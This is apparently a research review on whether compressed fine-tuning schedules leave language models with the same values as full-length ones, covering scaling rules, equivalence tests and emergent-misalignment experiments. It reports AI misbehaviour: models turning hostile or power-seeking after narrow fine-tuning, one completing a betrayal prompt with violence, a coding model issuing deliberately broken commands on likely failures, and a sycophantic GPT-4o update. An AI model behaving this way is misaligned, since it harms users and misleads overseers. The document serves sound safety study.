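# Metrics for judging whether compressed and full-length fine-tuning runs reach the same values

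## Compressed runs, full-length runs and what counts as a value

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights through a long round of training on a huge body of text. They then fine-tune the model, which means adjusting the weights by training on smaller collections of data chosen for a purpose. Many developers keep fine-tuning a model on fresh data for months after its release. Each round may make the model better at its job and also shift its values a little in ways nobody intended, for instance towards flattery.

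Researchers who want to study such shifts in the laboratory have good reason to shorten the process. A full-length run fine-tunes a model on a stream of data at its original pace, update size and order. A compressed run is meant to imitate the full-length run in fewer steps. It is a fair substitute only if it leaves the model with the same values, and checking this requires a measure that can detect small differences in values.

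### Inside a fine-tuning run

In supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, the data are prompts paired with the answers the model should learn to give. The training program takes a batch of these pairs, say sixteen, and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired answers a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Each round of adjustments is called an update, or step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) updates the weights in the same way, but it trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

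A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during the run, and the last one is the endpoint. Researchers can compare checkpoints to find when a change happened. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved a checkpoint every 100 or 500 steps, depending on the dataset, and asked each one the same 550 questions on contested topics.

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. An adapted weight matrix W becomes W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank) and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) used this rank to train models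 on three tasks in turn, merging each finished addition into the weights before starting the next task. A company that updates its model every week could do the same.

A run's endpoint also depends on chance, because the order of the examples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices are random. A single number, the seed, fixes both. Comparing runs that differ only in seed shows how much the endpoint varies by chance alone.

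Activations are the numbers that pass from layer to layer inside a model while it processes a text. Unlike weights, which stay fixed between prompts, activations change with every word. A researcher can feed the same sentence to two endpoints and compare their activations.

### Six months in an afternoon

Suppose a company updates its assistant every week for six months, each time on 4,000 new conversations. With a batch size of 16, each weekly update takes 250 steps, and all 26 weeks take 6,500. A laboratory has the recorded data and a copy of the original model, and wants the result by evening.

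Much of the six months is spent waiting between updates, which the laboratory can skip without changing the result because the weights do not change during that time. The computing time remains, and it grows with the number of runs. Ten seeds, three models and two versions of the data make sixty runs, which take three months on one set of machines if each run's 6,500 steps take a day and a half. With batches of 128, about 813 steps cover the same data, and each run may fit into an afternoon if the hardware can process the larger batch in parallel.

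Weekly updates are plausible. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) reports that providers update deployed models in cycles of weeks to months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a faster case, a coding model that the company Cursor retrains on user reactions and ships as often as every five hours. The model learned unwanted habits, such as issuing deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those examples instead of penalizing them. The current model also takes part in the conversations that train its successor. A laboratory that replays a recorded stream leaves out this feedback loop, whether or not it compresses the run.

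There are three ways to compress, and in practice they mix:

- Larger updates. The laboratory raises the learning rate, so that each step moves the weights further, and makes fewer passes through the data.
- Fewer updates. It averages the gradient over more examples before each move, or merges several weeks into one round of training.
- Changed data order. It shuffles the weeks together or sorts the examples. This saves no steps by itself, but merging weeks usually destroys their order anyway.

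None of this would matter if the gradient for a given batch were the same wherever the weights happened to be. Take two weeks of data, A and B, with gradients g_A and g_B, a learning rate η and starting weights θ₀. Plain gradient descent in sequence gives

θ₂ = θ₀ − η g_A(θ₀) − η g_B(θ₁), where θ₁ = θ₀ − η g_A(θ₀).

A single merged step of the same total size gives θ₀ − η[g_A(θ₀) + g_B(θ₀)]. Sequential steps differ because they compute B's gradient after the update on A has moved the weights. For small η the gap is about η²H_B g_A, where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast B's gradient changes as the weights move. With the weeks swapped, the gap becomes η²H_A g_B. Each gap is tiny, but it grows with the square of the learning rate, and thousands of them can add up. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) likewise argues that every update changes the loss landscape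 for later updates, so the order of the data carries its own signal.

Merging training rounds can affect a model's values. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then trained it by DPO in repeated cycles. The preferred answers came from the previous cycle's model and the rejected answers from the initial one. The trait tended to grow, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous weights, but mostly did not when each cycle restarted from the initial model. Each arm generated its own data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of merging updates, but it is still a reason to distrust a compressed run that replaces a chain of updates with one update from the initial model.

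### Skills, dispositions and what lies behind them

Task performance is a poor guide to a model's dispositions, though it is easy to measure and is the obvious way to compare a compressed run with a full-length one. Dispositions are tendencies to act or answer in a certain way across many situations, such as sycophancy or a willingness to deceive.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the order of fine-tuning tasks affected a model's compliance with harmful requests much more than its coding score. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders, then tested each resulting model on 240 harmful requests. The original model complied with 5.8% of them. The fine-tuned models complied with between 19.6% and 52.1%, depending on the order, while their coding scores averaged 52.8 with a standard deviation of one point. Compliance varied far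 less across three seeds of one order than across the six orders, so random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation for the spread. The three tasks differ from one another much more than one week's conversations differ from the next, so reordering a real stream of conversations would probably have a smaller effect.

OpenAI's tests had the same blind spot in April 2025, when it released a GPT‑4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that offline evaluations "generally looked good" and that users in a small trial seemed to like the model, though a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. None of the tests required before release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

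Comparing dispositions requires scores for several of them. Bhatia and colleagues sorted their questions into eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each question. A second model estimated the probabilities that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic, and averaging these gave three scores per topic. Such a set of scores is a value profile, and a change in it during training is drift. The scores are kept separate because averaging them into one number would let a rise on one topic cancel a fall on another. When the team fine-tuned a small Llama model on real chat logs, the average neutral probability on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training.

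Bhatia and colleagues treat stances as observable and values as the latent causes of those stances. A model's descriptions of itself are even weaker evidence of its values than its stances are. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, and the predictions correlated with the measured behaviour at only +0.04. Showing the models the exact test items raised this to +0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did no worse, at +0.28. So the answers mostly reflect a general picture of AI assistants. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a similar gap between self-description and behaviour across 25 models, many of which endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended impulsive choices to users. *Questionnaire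 Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls the difference between questionnaire answers and an agent's behaviour the "response-behavior gap".

For the weekly-updated assistant, this means that two endpoints could give identical answers to a questionnaire and still treat users differently. They could also behave alike on every test because of different internal mechanisms, and then might behave differently in a situation nobody tested. Calling these tendencies "values" does not imply that the model wants anything.

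### Why so much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT‑4o for one pass on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code, and the model then gave hostile or power-seeking answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, according to *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, the team's list of follow-up ideas. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

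Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on twelve open models with two seeds each. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two, since any fine-tuning may weaken safe behaviour somewhat. One prompt was the unfinished sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it by saying it would end the friendship, while the insecure-code copy said it would take a gun and go looking for the person. Only two of the twelve models showed the effect on both seeds.

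The timing of the misalignment matters most for compression. The runs lasted about 40 steps, with a checkpoint every few steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the coding skill by step 8 with no significant loss of alignment, and it became misaligned afterwards. A laboratory that tunes its compressed run until the task score matches that of the full-length run could therefore stop just before a change in values that occurs in the full-length run.

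Emergent misalignment is convenient to study because it is easy to produce and its cause is known, and researchers have examined it with many kinds of metrics. But it has serious defects as a model of slow drift, one of which is its size. In an experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Ordinary data have a much smaller effect. In *Objective Matters* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless tasks moved scores for "Dark Triad" traits such as narcissism only modestly, and at small and medium training budgets most of the shifts were within the margin of error. A metric that detects emergent misalignment may therefore miss the shifts that ordinary data produce.

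Emergent misalignment also develops quickly. A run of forty steps leaves little to compress and cannot show how small discrepancies build up over 6,500 steps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift in agents that learn from experience as happening over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any single step. Researchers also induce emergent misalignment on purpose, using data that all push the model in one direction. A company's weekly conversations push it in many directions and partly cancel out, so the order and grouping of updates could matter more or less than in those experiments.

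### The available measures and the missing experiment

Three kinds of metric could compare the two final models. Behavioural tests give both models the same prompts or tasks and compare what they do. Activation measures give both models the same text and compare the numbers they compute internally, either across the whole representation or along a trait direction (a line in activation space along which something like honesty increases or decreases). Weight distances compare the models' weights without using any prompts.

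No published experiment appears to have trained a model on the same stream of data in both a full-length and a compressed run, then compared the values of the two resulting models. The evidence is therefore indirect.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether compressed and full-length runs reach the same values in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, some that fell smoothly and others that cycled up and down. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better alignment than the other. The largest such advantage shrank as they sampled more answers, and no schedule gave meaningfully better alignment at a similar or lower loss. This is mildly encouraging for compression, since alignment seemed to depend more on the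 loss than on the schedule. But the team was looking for a schedule that avoids misalignment, using one dataset that produces a great deal of it, and failing to find a difference does not show that two endpoints are equivalent.

A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) compares two DPO runs that finish with the same penalty for straying from the reference model. One used that penalty throughout its 200 steps, while the other first spent 200 steps under a penalty twice as strong. Over five seeds, the second run ended with worse logic scores (p = 0.032). Sycophancy scores also differed (p = 0.109), but that result leaves open whether the route changed the disposition or five seeds were too few to tell.

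## What it means for two training schedules to end in the same place

A compressed schedule and a full-length one should count as ending in the same place if each, repeated with many seeds, gives the same distribution of outcomes. Requiring two individual runs to have identical weights, or to give identical answers to every prompt, would be too strict, because two full-length runs with different seeds would already fail.

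### Identical weights, identical answers or the same distribution

Two full-length runs with different seeds end with different weights, even if everything else is the same. Weights can also differ between models that behave identically. For example, replacing the LoRA matrices A and B with MA and BM⁻¹, where M is any invertible matrix, changes both matrices but not their product BA, so the model answers exactly as before.

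Answers also differ between seeds. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, trained several designs of small language model from scratch, with three seeds each. The three runs of one design finished with perplexities of 33.93, 34.35 and 34.37. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so these runs must have assigned different probabilities to the same words. Fine-tuned runs should end closer together because they start from shared weights, but compliance with harmful requests still differed somewhat between seeds in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's fine-tuning experiment. If a laboratory rejected a compressed run for not answering exactly like one full-length run, it would have to reject a second full-length run too.

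Let v(θ) be the score of a model with weights θ on one trait, and let θ_F(s) and θ_C(s) be the final weights of the full-length and compressed runs with seed s. Under the remaining standard, the two schedules are equivalent on that trait if v(θ_F(s)) and v(θ_C(s)) have the same distribution as s varies. To be equivalent on a whole value profile, the schedules must meet this standard for every trait in it.

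Two schedules can produce the same average result but differ in their spread and extremes, so all three need comparing. Suppose every full-length endpoint complies with 10% of harmful requests, while nine in ten compressed endpoints comply with none and the tenth complies with all of them. Both schedules average 10%, but anyone studying rare disasters would draw opposite conclusions from them. *Comparison of alternative approaches for difference, noninferiority, and equivalence testing* describes a statistical test of whether a chosen percentile, such as the cutoff for the worst 5% of outcomes, is close enough to a target value.

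A company trains its assistant once, so the resulting model is a single draw from the distribution of outcomes its schedule could produce. Because the standard compares distributions, compressed runs that meet it can show how likely a certain drift was under that schedule, but not whether this particular model drifted.

### How scaling rules work

Researchers have developed theory on when fewer, larger steps lead to the same distribution of endpoints as more, smaller steps. Its practical results are scaling rules for adjusting the learning rate and other settings when the batch size changes.

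The simplest rule is for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on random batches. When the batch size is multiplied by κ, the learning rate should be multiplied by κ too. *How to Scale Your EMA* (Busbridge, Ramapuram and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the gradients barely change over κ steps on batches of size B with learning rate η, the total movement is the same as that of one step on all κB examples with learning rate κη. This assumption ignores the difference between sequential and merged steps, which was the original reason to doubt compression.

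Stochastic differential equations (SDEs) put the rule on firmer ground. The gradient of a random batch is the average gradient over all the data plus noise, and the covariance of the noise is Σ/B, so larger batches are less noisy. When η is small, a continuous random path approximates the chain of small jumps:

dX = −∇f(X) dt + √(η/B) Σ(X)^½ dW

Here f is the loss over all the data, W is Brownian motion (a continuous random walk), and k training steps correspond to time t = kη. The first term moves the weights toward lower loss, and the second adds random noise. Batch size and learning rate appear only as the ratio η/B. If the laboratory multiplies both by 4, the equation stays the same, and a quarter as many steps cover the same time. For the weekly-updated assistant, that means batches of 64 instead of 16, four times the learning rate, and 1,625 steps instead of 6,500.

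The two runs do not follow the same path, and the theory does not require it. It compares them through test functions, which are numbers that one can compute from the weights, such as the loss, the size of the gradient or, in principle, a sycophancy score. In the definition used by Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, an SDE approximates SGD if for every well-behaved test function g there is a constant C such that

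|E g(x_k) − E g(X_kη)| ≤ Cη

at every step k up to a fixed horizon. The E stands for the average over the randomness of training, which in practice means over seeds. Two schedules that approximate the same SDE must therefore agree on the average of g, up to a small error. This is a version of the distribution standard, and it reaches beyond averages of the score itself, because the square of a score is another test function and gives its variance.

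Most language models are trained with Adam, not plain SGD. Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares, and moves each weight by η·m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. Because Adam divides by √v, its scaling rule differs from SGD's.

A simplified case shows why, with Adam, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. Suppose the average gradient is a constant ḡ and the noise, of size σ, is much larger. Then √v is close to σ and each step is about ηg/σ. After k steps the weights have moved by kηḡ/σ on average, with a variance of kη². If the batch is made four times larger and the number of steps is cut to a quarter, σ halves. Keeping the variance at kη² then requires doubling η, since (k/4)(2η)² = kη². Doubling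 η also keeps the average movement the same, because (k/4)(2η)ḡ/(σ/2) = kηḡ/σ.

Malladi and colleagues prove the general rule for a batch size multiplied by κ:

- The learning rate becomes √κ·η.
- β₁ becomes 1 − κ(1 − β₁), and β₂ changes in the same way.
- ε becomes ε/√κ.

When the batch size grows from 16 to 64 (κ = 4), the learning rate doubles, β₁ goes from 0.9 to 0.6, β₂ goes from 0.999 to 0.996, and ε halves. The changes to β₁ and β₂ keep Adam's moving averages covering the same number of examples. At β₁ = 0.9, the average covers about 10 steps, or 160 examples in batches of 16. At β₁ = 0.6, it covers about 2.5 steps, which is again 160 examples in batches of 64.

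The rule stops working at fairly small values of κ. The plan to fit the six months into an afternoon raises the batch size from 16 to 128, which gives κ = 8 and a β₁ of 0.2. Above κ = 10, β₁ becomes negative, which makes no sense. Some researchers use β₁^κ instead, which is nearly the same when β₁ is close to 1 but gives 0.43 rather than 0.2 here. The proven error bound, C(1 + κ)η², also grows with κ.

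### Accuracy as the only test function

Malladi and colleagues tested their rule on image classifiers and language models. On a small image benchmark, accuracy at batch sizes of 256 and 8,192 differed by at most 3 points. In the larger experiments, results from small and large batches differed by at most 1.5 points of accuracy or 0.5 of perplexity. They also tracked gradient size and gradient noise in some runs, but did not measure anything like a disposition.

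The theorem covers a trait score if the score changes smoothly with the weights. But the constant C may differ for each test function, and nobody knows it in advance. If a trait shifts sharply when the weights move a little, C can be so large that the guarantee is useless at the learning rates people use. Experimenters usually check accuracy, which the theorem doesn't cover because accuracy jumps when an answer flips from wrong to right.

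So when a compressed run matches a full-length run on accuracy, that is no evidence that they match on sycophancy, which has to be measured separately. DeepSeek-V3.1's coding skill, similarly, was no guide to when it became misaligned. A laboratory that wants some support from the theory should at least score traits by the probability a model gives to, say, a flattering answer, because that probability changes smoothly, unlike a count of the model's single most likely answers.

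### Objections to the scaling rules

Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, dispute the reasoning behind the rule for Adam and its simpler relative RMSprop. They object that rescaling the batch leaves the SDE's equation unchanged but alters its initial condition, because the initial value of v changes relative to the noise. This doesn't matter when v starts at zero, as it usually does, but it can affect a run that inherits its averages from earlier training. A more serious objection is that the derivation requires the noise to be much larger than the gradient, which is mostly true near the end of training. The rule may not hold early on, when the model is learning fast. They also point out that keeping the SDE unchanged does not preserve the path, because a larger learning rate makes each step faster and noisier whatever the batch size.

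The alternative from Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues preserves an upper bound on the final loss and the relative speeds of the weights and the two averages, rather than the whole process. For AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at every step (weight decay), making the batch four times larger again means doubling the learning rate, but with β₁ = 0.8, β₂ = 0.998 and double the weight decay. They see no reason in principle to prefer either rule, though theirs did somewhat better on a small language model. Their rule is the less attractive of the two for compression, because a bound on the loss is a single test function and has no bearing on values.

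More recent work weakens the case for any universal scaling rule. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) tested a newer optimizer called Muon with 216 combinations of scaling choices on language modelling and 648 on image classification. The best combination varied with both the task and the batch size. In language modelling, once the batch was eight times the original, both rules derived from theory did worse than leaving the settings unchanged.

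Part of the explanation is that different directions in weight space need different rules for scaling the learning rate with batch size. Where the loss curves steeply relative to the noise, the best learning rate grows almost in proportion to the batch size, and elsewhere it grows with the square root. Dang and colleagues increased the batch size sixteenfold partway through a run and kept small-batch updates only in the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the resulting loss gap over the next stretch of training, while doing the same in 768 random directions removed at most 3%. These were pretraining runs measured by loss, but they show that a large-batch run can go wrong mainly in a tiny part of weight space, which a metric that averages over the whole space could easily miss.

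All of these derivations assume that every batch is an independent random draw from one fixed body of data. Real streams break this assumption, because a company's conversations in December differ from those in July and the model trains on them in chronological order. To describe such a stream, the SDE would need a loss f that changes from week to week. If a laboratory enlarges the batches only within each week, the theory still roughly applies. If it shuffles all 26 weeks together, the compressed run satisfies the assumption but the full-length run it is supposed to imitate does not. The two runs then follow different equations, and changing the learning rate does not fix that. The theory therefore does not guarantee that the two runs end in the same place when the data is reordered, and the laboratory has to compare the endpoints by experiment.

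### Testing for equivalence

The usual way to compare two groups of runs is to test whether they differ. *The Viscosity of Logic* did so for sycophancy and got a p-value of 0.109, above the customary threshold of 0.05. This does not show that the groups are the same. As Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, a p-value above 0.05 means only that the data would not be surprising if the true difference were zero, and they might be just as unsurprising if it were large. Noisier experiments are also more likely to find no significant difference, so if that result counted as equivalence, a noisy experiment with two seeds would find equivalence more often than a careful one with fifty.

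Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The laboratory declares an equivalence margin m, the largest difference that still counts as the same, before seeing the results. It then assumes that the schedules differ by at least m and tries to refute this in both directions, which is why the procedure is called two one-sided tests (TOST). If D is the observed difference in average score and SE its standard error, both of these must hold:

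(D + m)/SE > t and (D − m)/SE < −t

where t is the one-sided critical value, about 1.7 for a few dozen runs. The same check in another form is that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie between −m and +m.

Suppose the compressed runs are 1 point more sycophantic than the full-length runs and the margin is 3 points. If the standard error is 1 point, the interval runs from −0.7 to 2.7 and the schedules pass because it stays within the margin, but if the standard error is 2 points, the interval widens to −2.4 to 4.4 and they fail. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case.

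Two schedules can differ detectably and still be equivalent. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared five small-model designs in ten pairs. All ten pairs passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.03 in loss, although six showed a small but detectable difference. Their procedure is flawed for judging compressed runs because they estimated uncertainty by resampling batches of validation text, not seeds. It shows only that particular trained models score alike. A claim about schedules has to treat the run as the unit of analysis, because testing one trained model, even on a million questions, doesn't show what another seed would have produced.

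### Choosing the margin

The choice of margin alone can determine whether two models count as equivalent. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's comparison, the largest difference between two designs was 0.023. That pair would have failed at a margin of 0.02, while at 0.05 a different kind of model, which had served as the example of non-equivalence, would have counted as equivalent.

Ideally, the margin is the smallest difference that anyone would care about. Where no theory or practical consideration determines this difference, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available resources can detect, which is about 0.41 standard deviations with 100 observations per group. This is practical for psychology but awkward here, because a laboratory with less computing time would get a looser definition of "the same values".

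Drug regulation offers another approach. Makers of biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological drugs, have to show that their product matches the original even though the original varies from batch to batch. *An evaluation roadmap for critical quality attributes from tier 1* sets the margin at f × σ_R, where σ_R is the standard deviation of the original product and f is a constant. Full-length runs can serve as the original. If their sycophancy scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds and f is 1, the margin is 2 points. This fits the distribution standard well, since it tests whether switching schedules matters more than switching seeds. One perverse result is that a compressed run passes more easily when the full-length schedule is more erratic.

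A margin in percentage points is misleading for rare behaviours. A rise in threats from 0.5% to 2.5% of answers is within a 2-point margin but is a fivefold increase. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, which deals with medical prediction models, uses a ratio instead and counts two risks as equivalent if one is between 0.80 and 1.25 times the other. However, when a behaviour almost never occurs, estimating a ratio takes an enormous number of answers.

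The margin also has to be small compared with the drift, because the laboratory wants the compressed run to reproduce that drift. If six months of full-length training raise sycophancy by 6 points, a compressed run that raised it by only 1 point would pass with a margin of 5, despite missing most of the effect. About a quarter of the expected drift, 1.5 points here, would be a defensible limit. It should apply in both directions, since a compressed run that misses a change is as bad a stand-in as one that produces a change full-length training would not.

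### Ten traits at once

A claim that two schedules produce the same values requires every score in the value profile to pass, which makes it hard to establish even when it is true. Suppose two schedules do produce the same values, and a laboratory tests ten traits with 80% power, meaning each test has an 80% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten pass is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

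To get back to an 80% chance overall, each test needs about 98% power, which takes roughly 1.8 times as many observations per trait. In practice traits move together, so the joint chance lies between 11% and 80%. The laboratory can also test only the few traits the study is about, as long as it names them beforehand.

When a claim requires all ten tests to pass, the laboratory does not have to make each test stricter to guard against false claims. If even one trait truly lies outside its margin, that trait's test passes at most 5% of the time, so all ten tests pass together at most 5% of the time. By contrast, ten independent ordinary tests for a difference, each at the 5% level, produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

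### Churn and the audit of quantized models

Quantization researchers already make hundreds of equivalence claims about language models. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, so that a model takes up less memory. These researchers call the result a "compressed" model, but they mean that its weights are smaller, not that its training was shortened. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, used published answers to individual test questions to collect 1,707 comparisons between a quantized model and its original, each on one task.

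The median difference in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median churn, the share of questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, was 12%. The difference in accuracy was smaller because most of the changes cancelled out. In 145 of the comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they still differed on individual questions. In the most extreme case, a geography test of 198 questions, the quantized model got 34 questions (17.17%) wrong that the other model got right, and another 34 right that the other model got wrong.

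Singh also examined published claims that a quantized model is as good as the original. None of the 16 eligible claims stated a margin in advance or included the individual answers a reader would need to check it. Ten used only phrases such as "negligible" loss. The claims may still be true. Singh estimated that ten of the eleven evaluations with enough information were large enough to test a margin of 2 points.

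A controlled experiment in the same paper is closer to a comparison of two training schedules, because it compares two altered models with each other. Singh quantized Qwen2.5-7B with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and gave both versions the same 1,000 school mathematics problems. Averaged over five seeds, their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.12% of the answers went from right to wrong between the versions and 8.54% from wrong to right, a total churn of 17.66%. The seed determined only which texts the methods used for calibration, yet changing it reversed which version scored higher in five of eight such comparisons.

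Churn also determines how many questions an equivalence test needs. When both models answer the same questions, the number is

n = p(z_α + z)²/m²

where p is the churn, m is the margin, z_α is 1.645 for a 5% error rate, and z depends on the desired power. Singh sets z to 0.8416 for 80% power, which gives 2,730 questions for a margin of 2 points in the GPTQ and AWQ case.

That value of z is too low. Singh plans for a true difference of zero, so random error can push the result past the margin on either side. With z = 0.8416, the chance of failing is 20% at each limit, so the power is 60%. The appendix that derives the formula justifies the one-sided z_α but leaves out the second way to fail. For 80% power, the chance of failing at each limit can be only 10%, which requires z = 1.2816. Both Lakens and Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, split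 the failure probability this way when the true difference is zero. The requirement then rises from 2,730 to about 3,781 questions, and every other number in Singh's planning tables rises by the same 39%. The ten adequate evaluations still have enough questions. If the true difference were the observed 0.58 points, the test would need about 5,400 questions.

When a laboratory uses these methods to compare values, the formula works for binary answers, such as right or wrong, or flattering or not, but not for the graded ratings that many value tests produce. The laboratory can also conclude little from the churn between a full-length and a compressed endpoint until it knows the churn between two full-length endpoints with different seeds. If both figures are 15%, the churn is no evidence that compression altered anything. But if two full-length runs disagree on 5% of the items and the compressed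 run disagrees with each on 15%, something has changed, even if all three have the same average score.

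## Experiments that change the training schedule and measure dispositions

Few experiments have changed the training schedule and measured the effect on a model's dispositions. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers usually run a fine-tuning safety experiment only once, with fixed settings, because of the compute required. Some teams, however, have varied the learning rate, the batch size or the order of the data and measured misalignment or compliance with harmful requests.

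### Equal coding scores, unequal values

Schreiber and Goldstein's emergent misalignment runs give the clearest evidence that two models can match on a task and differ in disposition. The team trained each model for one pass over 5,400 code examples, about 40 steps in batches of 128, using LoRA at rank 32. They scored a checkpoint in two ways roughly every five steps.

The first score was progress on the task. A code security score, CS, falls as the model learns to write insecure code, so

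task progress = 100 × (CS_initial − CS_current) / (CS_initial − CS_final).

The second was alignment. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times. The sentences covered eight categories, among them deception, power seeking and self-preservation. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each completion from 0 to 10, with 10 for fully aligned. The alignment gap is the secure-code copy's average score minus the insecure-code copy's. For every run that ended with a significant gap, the team worked backwards to the latest checkpoint without one. Five of the twelve open models had a significant gap on at least one seed:

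| Model | Final gap, first seed | Final gap, second seed | Last checkpoint without a significant gap (task progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | step 8 (93.3%); step 8 (100%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | step 24 (96.6%); step 12 (75.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99, not significant | 2.06 | step 28 (87.2%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34, not significant | 2.29 | step 36 (98.5%) |
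| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34, not significant | 1.00 | step 32 (100%) |

On average, 93% of the task learning came before misalignment appeared. In the second DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned the whole task by step 8, and its alignment gap was 4.42 points by the end of the run. The coding score stops rising once the model has mastered the task, but the updates keep changing the weights. Equal task scores therefore show that both models have learned the task, but they don't measure how much further training has changed either one.

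Results also vary considerably between the two seeds. Three models show the effect on only one seed, and DeepSeek-V3.1's two seeds differ by 1.36 points, which is more than the whole effect in Qwen3-235B. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a gap of 0.33 on one seed and −0.37 on the other, so the second insecure-code copy was slightly better aligned than its control. The count of two consistent models out of twelve is slightly uncertain because Llama-3.1-8B has a result for only one seed. Both consistent models have more than 200 billion parameters. A laboratory that tests its compressed schedule on a small model may find no misalignment in either run, but that would not be evidence about larger models.

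The analysis counts a checkpoint as "safe" if the comparison gave p ≥ 0.05, which wrongly treats failure to detect a difference as proof of equivalence. The first seed of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a gap of 1.34 points with p = 0.205. This implies a standard error of about 1.06, so only a gap above roughly 2.1 points would have been significant. If the checkpoint tests were equally imprecise, a model could lose two points of alignment out of ten and still count as safe.

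Schreiber and Goldstein also gave some of the early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out hidden misalignment. With these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, much closer to the fully trained copy (52–53%) than to the secure-code copy (21–27%). It had apparently acquired most of the disposition before it showed under ordinary prompts. But when the prompt told DeepSeek-V3.1 to be evil, its early-stopped copy gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code copy (36%) than to the fully trained copy (74%).

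Different dispositions also changed at different times. Thirteen runs lost accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and seven lost alignment on the sentence completions. Only five of the fifteen affected runs lost both. One Llama-3.1-70B model had learned none of the coding task at the last checkpoint before its truthfulness fell. No single stopping point would have matched the full run's task, alignment and truthfulness scores at once.

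Misalignment does not always appear late. When the team trained the same twelve models on reckless medical advice, all twelve became misaligned, on average after only 38.6% of the fall in training loss, and none stayed aligned until 90%. Reckless medical advice, unlike insecure code, is already close to the subject matter of the alignment questions, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that this explains the timing.

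### Learning rate and batch size

OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein changed the learning rate. At 0.03 times the original rate, the alignment gap shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. The slower run had no extra steps to compensate for the lower rate, so it probably moved the weights much less. That makes it closer to a run that stopped early than to the same training at a different pace. Conversely, a laboratory that raises the learning rate to compress training could add a lot of misalignment while the task score rises by only two or three per cent.

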